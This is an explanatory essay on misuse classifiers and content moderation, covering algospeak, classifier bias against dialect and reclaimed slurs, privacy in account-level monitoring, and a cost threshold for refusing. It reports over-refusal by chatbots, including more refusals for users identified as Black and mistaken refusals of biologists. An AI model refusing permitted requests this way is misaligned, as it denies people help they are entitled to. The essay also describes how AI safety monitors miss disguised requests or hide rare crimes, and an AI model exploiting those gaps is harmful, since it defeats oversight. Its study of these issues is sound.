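By early 2026, Google and Anthropic had both shown that monitoring every conversation could take little compute, and Google was running probes in its public products. By the end of the year, Anthropic had decided that its filters were not good enough for its next models.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. On 30 November 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Anthropic had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*,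 2026).

The article's headline merges this pause with a separate decision to delay training. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay of at least six weeks applies to the first stage of training for the next model. Its main purposes are to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. The pause on general release depends on the classifiers, and the passage CyberScoop quotes gives no end date.

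The passage also omits error rates and the kind of misuse the classifiers missed, so outsiders can't tell how large the shortfall is. The filters could have the same recall as last year's and still be too weak for this year's model. A more capable model can give more dangerous help, so each missed request can do more harm, and it may also understand disguised requests that its predecessors couldn't.

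## False alarms and the cost of inferring intent

Once Anna learns that "the dentist" meant her party, she may start to suspect everyone who mentions a dentist. Similarly, a moderation system trained on posts in which ordinary words carry a hostile second meaning will catch more such posts but may also flag people who use the words innocently. Emoji training led Kirk and colleagues' classifier to flag more of the neutral sentences about a new manager.

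Like the suspicious requests in the Bayesian calculation, a disguised word is evidence of harm, but it is weaker evidence the more often harmless posts contain one. Suppose 60% of harmful posts on some subject contain a disguised word and 15% of harmless ones do, about the share Zhao found among movie-recap videos. A disguised word then multiplies the odds of harm by four, from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. If half of the harmless posts contained one, it would multiply the odds by only 1.2.

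### Why people disguise harmless words

In *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, Klug and Yurechko (2023) describe interviews they and Ella Steen held with 19 TikTok creators in the summer of 2022. The creators, 16 of whom were White, lived in the United States, Britain and Canada, were 19 to 32 years old, and had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers.

Most of the creators said TikTok had cited them for breaking a rule, such as those on harassment, dangerous acts or nudity, and several had lost videos or been temporarily unable to post. All of them considered the videos harmless. A queer creator used an anti-gay slur in a reclaimed way, and TikTok removed the posts as hate speech. Another lost an educational video about sexual assault after writing out the word "harassment". A third, who reviewed books, used an emoji in place of "murder" when describing a plot.

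Some creators also feared shadowbanning, in which a platform quietly shows a post to fewer people. Three were sceptical, and one of them called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language". Several disliked having to use it because avoiding the filter took time away from making good videos.

The researchers found these creators by searching TikTok for algospeak, so the interviews can't show how common such fears are among creators in general. The interviews also give only the creators' side of each dispute, since TikTok did not explain its decisions to the researchers.

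*They Edited Out her Nip Nops* (Calhoun and Fawcett, 2023) found that creators most often disguised words about race, gender and sex. But the habit had spread to posts at little risk of removal, where people disguised words to be funny, to comment on society or to show their politics. *American Speech*'s column *Among the New Words* similarly describes people avoiding words they merely assume to be banned, "just in case".

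In the Illinois News Bureau's *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, Calhoun says that people of all backgrounds censor themselves on TikTok, but those who expressed the most fear came mainly from marginalised groups. A large share of the study's examples came from Black, transgender and queer creators. After TikTok's text-to-speech feature misread "le$bean", a disguised spelling of "lesbian", as "le dollar bean", many lesbian users adopted the phrase to describe themselves. A filter that treated the phrase as suspicious would mostly flag posts by lesbians.

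### The missing evidence about suppression

Calhoun points out that there are no public statistics on how TikTok moderates different groups. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) puts automated removals at more than 100 million videos every quarter. If 1% of those were mistakes, more than a million harmless videos would be removed each quarter, but the total doesn't reveal the error rate. The study surveyed creators about removal and suppression, which can show who feels censored but not why a particular video reached few people.

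Creators often infer a shadowban from a drop in views, which could also mean that the audience was less interested. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, tested whether the platform suppressed one side of three political disputes. They recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour for nearly four weeks in April 2026. When they treated each hourly count as separate evidence, they found an apparently overwhelming difference between the sides. But hourly counts for the same video are nearly identical. When they assigned the accounts to sides at random and used the same method, they still found a spurious difference 95% of the time.

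They then compared whole accounts using Cliff's δ, the probability that a random account from one side has greater reach than a random account from the other, minus the probability of the reverse. Cliff's δ was 0.08 for videos about Donald Trump and 0.06 for videos about Israel and Palestine, neither distinguishable from zero. The third topic, immigration enforcement, had too few accounts to support a conclusion.

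The audit rules out only large effects, above a δ of about 0.5. At that level, an account on the favoured side would have greater reach than one on the other side about 75% of the time. The audit also couldn't detect suppression that affected both sides equally, and it didn't compare plain wording with disguised wording. Ibrahim and Girmay say that only the platform's own logs could distinguish demotion from the audience's choices. Researchers have therefore documented creators' fear of suppression much better than the suppression itself.

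### Reclaimed slurs, counter-speech and dialect

Much better evidence shows that classifiers make the kind of mistakes creators describe. For *HATECHECK*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 short test sentences after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people from organisations that work on online hate. The test pairs hateful sentences with harmless ones that look similar, such as reclaimed slurs and counter-speech (replies that oppose hate and often quote it).

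The table shows the percentage of sentences that each of four detectors flagged. The first two were BERT models trained on different datasets, and SiftNinja was a commercial service.

| Type of sentence | BERT, first version | BERT, second version | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats (hateful) | 87 | 76 | 100 | 5 |
| Slurs used as insults (hateful) | 60 | 41 | 66 | 50 |
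| Reclaimed slurs (harmless) | 61 | 67 | 72 | 82 |
| Hate quoted to denounce it (harmless) | 73 | 67 | 84 | 20 |
| Hate negated, as in "No immigrant deserves to die" (harmless) | 87 | 88 | 96 | 4 |

All four detectors flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones. The two sets may contain different slurs, some of which the detectors recognize better than others, so this doesn't quite mean that they mistook reclaimed uses for hateful ones and vice versa. SiftNinja allowed most counter-speech, but it also allowed the great majority of hateful sentences that contained no slur. It seems to have reacted mainly to slurs, whether or not the writer meant them as insults.

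Dialect can cause similar errors. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, give an example in which Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. The two sentences can mean the same thing in African American English. The researchers also trained a classifier on each of two collections of labelled tweets, and used a program that estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The first classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of White users. The second wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive.

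Part of the bias came from the people who had labelled the tweets. Sap and colleagues asked new annotators whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. Without further information, they answered "yes" 42.5% of the time. When the researchers mentioned the dialect in the instructions, the figure fell to 33.1%, and when they asked annotators to consider the author's likely race, it fell to 30.1%. Three-quarters of the annotators were White, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

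*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes later work which found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on such labels would make both errors.

Telling a moderator about the speaker can prevent false alarms, but a platform usually doesn't know a user's race or sexuality. It would have to ask users or guess from what they write. Many people would reasonably object to a company keeping a list of such guesses, even if the company meant to treat them more fairly.

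### Newer systems make the same errors

In 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services. One of their datasets, ToxiGen, contains many hostile statements without slurs, along with an equal number of harmless ones. The results for three of the services show how differently a company can strike the balance between false alarms and missed hate:

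| Service | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 0.83 |
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 51.9% | 0.79 |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 35.5% | 0.65 |

Google's service missed the least hate but flagged more than a third of the harmless texts. It flagged 385 of 400 texts concerning Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Perspective had a higher AUC, so an operator could have caught much more hate by lowering its threshold. Changing the threshold would have helped less with Google's service, because its scores did not separate hateful texts from harmless ones well.

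Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four guard or moderation models and four general-purpose models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed way. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were more accurate than a program that always answered "reclaimed", and only when the prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. The systems generally agreed least with the annotators on the slur reclaimed in Black communities.

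Changing the written policy helped some models. When the researchers changed the policy given to Google's ShieldGemma to allow reclaimed language, its F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its estimated probability of a violation fell for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.06 for hateful posts and 0.13 for reclaimed ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. The larger fall for reclaimed posts suggests that it may have made some distinction.

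The test put the guard models at a disadvantage. Annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the guard models didn't have that information. WildGuard was also built for conversations with chatbots, not social media posts. The models are fairly old, so newer ones may do better, but even a perfect classifier couldn't tell who wrote an ambiguous sentence from the text alone.

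### When an AI service refuses

A false alarm on an AI service usually denies someone an answer, whereas on a social network it removes something a person has written. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) measured how refusals changed with clues about the user's identity. They took 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, for a one-sentence response to each. Some versions of the request stated that the user was Black, Singaporean or White, while others suggested an identity through dialect.

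Models refused the same task more often when the user was identified as Black. They almost never refused requests in African American or Singaporean English, but their answers to these were more negative in tone, especially about politics and religion. The models seem to have reacted more to an explicit mention of race than to what the user wanted.

The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of dialect. The researchers used a single wording for each dialect, refined with a language model's help. The African American version was also much more casual than the standard one, and that tone alone might have reduced refusals. We can also learn little from the sentence openings about questions on biology or computer security, where a refusal can hold up someone's work.

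An average refusal rate can hide a serious problem for specialists such as biologists. Anthropic's finished classifier system refused 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 conversations in a million. Suppose 1,000 of the million come from biologists, and half of the refusals are harmless conversations from this group. Biologists would then have one conversation in four refused by mistake, while most other users would never notice the filter. The true distribution may be much more even, but the best probe in Anthropic's tests flagged more harmless scientific questions than the main classifier, so specialists probably get more than their share of mistaken refusals.

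A specialist whose question is refused will often reword it and try again, as someone testing the filter would. If a stateful monitor treats each refusal as a reason for suspicion, one mistaken refusal makes another more likely. Security staff are especially vulnerable to this because their questions can look just like an attacker's.

### Correcting a wrong flag

An appeal can restore a post or an account, but only if the company tells the user what it did, so a creator can't appeal a shadowban that the platform doesn't admit to. Appeals are also slow for a chatbot user who needs an answer now, and they aren't always accurate. Human reviewers twice left up the monkey emoji posts that the Oversight Board thought clearly broke the rules. Appeals do give the company examples of its mistakes, which it can use to retrain the filter.

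Verified access can prevent false alarms. Anyone can claim to be a nurse, but a hospital can confirm who works there, and the operator can then loosen the filter for those accounts. This suits large institutions better than students, independent researchers or people whose employers are hard to check. It also gives criminals, who already steal API keys, a reason to steal verified accounts.

An operator can make false alarms less inconvenient by sending doubtful requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. If a weaker answer inconveniences an honest user a tenth as much as a refusal, the operator can accept ten times as many false alarms for the same total inconvenience. This protects against harm only when the weaker model can't provide the dangerous help. Users should also know when it happens, or they may mistake a poor answer for the best one available.

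Human review is feasible when flags are rare. Reviewing 500 flagged conversations at five minutes each would take about 42 hours. But it also means that a stranger reads those conversations, many of them innocent and some about health or other private matters.

### What the monitor has to remember

Account-level monitoring worsens this privacy problem. To combine clues from several conversations, an operator must keep some information from each one, along with an identifier that links them. To link different accounts, it may also need identifying details such as payment methods. It must keep this data for at least as long as a harmful project might take, including data on the great majority of users, who have done nothing wrong.

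The monitors described earlier store very different amounts of user data. Brown and colleagues' monitor rereads each user's most suspicious messages, so it has to store them. Isak and Dressman's checklist could in principle keep only a row of ones and zeros for each project. A short record exposes less if someone steals it, but it is harder to challenge. If the operator has deleted the conversation, neither the user nor a reviewer can check whether the model was right to record a 1 for a given item.

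Companies can learn from conversations without having staff read each one. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, has a language model summarise each conversation and leave out identifying details. A program then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few people, so analysts normally see only descriptions of what many users have in common.

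Clio's minimum group size protects people with unusual problems, but it also hides unusual crimes. If the minimum were 100 accounts, a campaign with 1,000 accounts could appear as a group, but Anna's five friends never would. Clio's privacy also depends on the language model leaving out private details. To stop the people in a suspicious group, someone has to link the group's description back to individual accounts. Aggregation reduces how many conversations people read, but it can't replace a record of each user when the danger comes from one person.

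### How much suspicion is enough

Suppose a wrong interruption costs C and a harmful request that goes through costs H. If the probability of harm is p, interrupting is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (C + H).

If an insult does as much harm as three wrongly removed posts, a platform should remove a post only when it is at least 25% likely to be an insult. If help with a weapon does as much harm as a million refusals, the threshold for refusing falls to about one in a million. This is the argument for monitoring widely for catastrophic harm, because a clue far too weak to justify removing a joke can justify a closer look at a request about a dangerous pathogen.

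In the formula, H should include only the harm that a refusal would prevent, because the user can often find the same information in a library or ask another model. If H included the whole harm, the operator would have to refuse everybody. In the earlier Bayesian example, the probability of harm was one in 10,000 before the user had done anything suspicious, which is already a hundred times the threshold for a weapon. Operators also have less drastic options than refusing, such as a second classifier, and these are preferable under the formula when p is small.

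The argument for broad monitoring is therefore strongest for the few subjects where a mistake could kill many people and the model provides help that is hard to get elsewhere. Even for these subjects, an operator should publish how often it refuses legitimate specialists, because false alarms affect those users most.

Applying the same standard to ordinary speech would be a mistake. Most rude or prejudiced posts do limited harm, and people sincerely disagree about what many of them mean. Direct threats are different, but platforms can often recognise them without treating every disguised word as a warning. Errors about reclaimed slurs and dialect also repeatedly affect the same groups, including people the rules are supposed to protect.

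Removing harmless content can also make detection worse. A platform that deletes plainly worded videos about sexual health gives their makers a reason to disguise their words. As more harmless people do this, disguised words become less useful for finding the few people who are hiding something dangerous.
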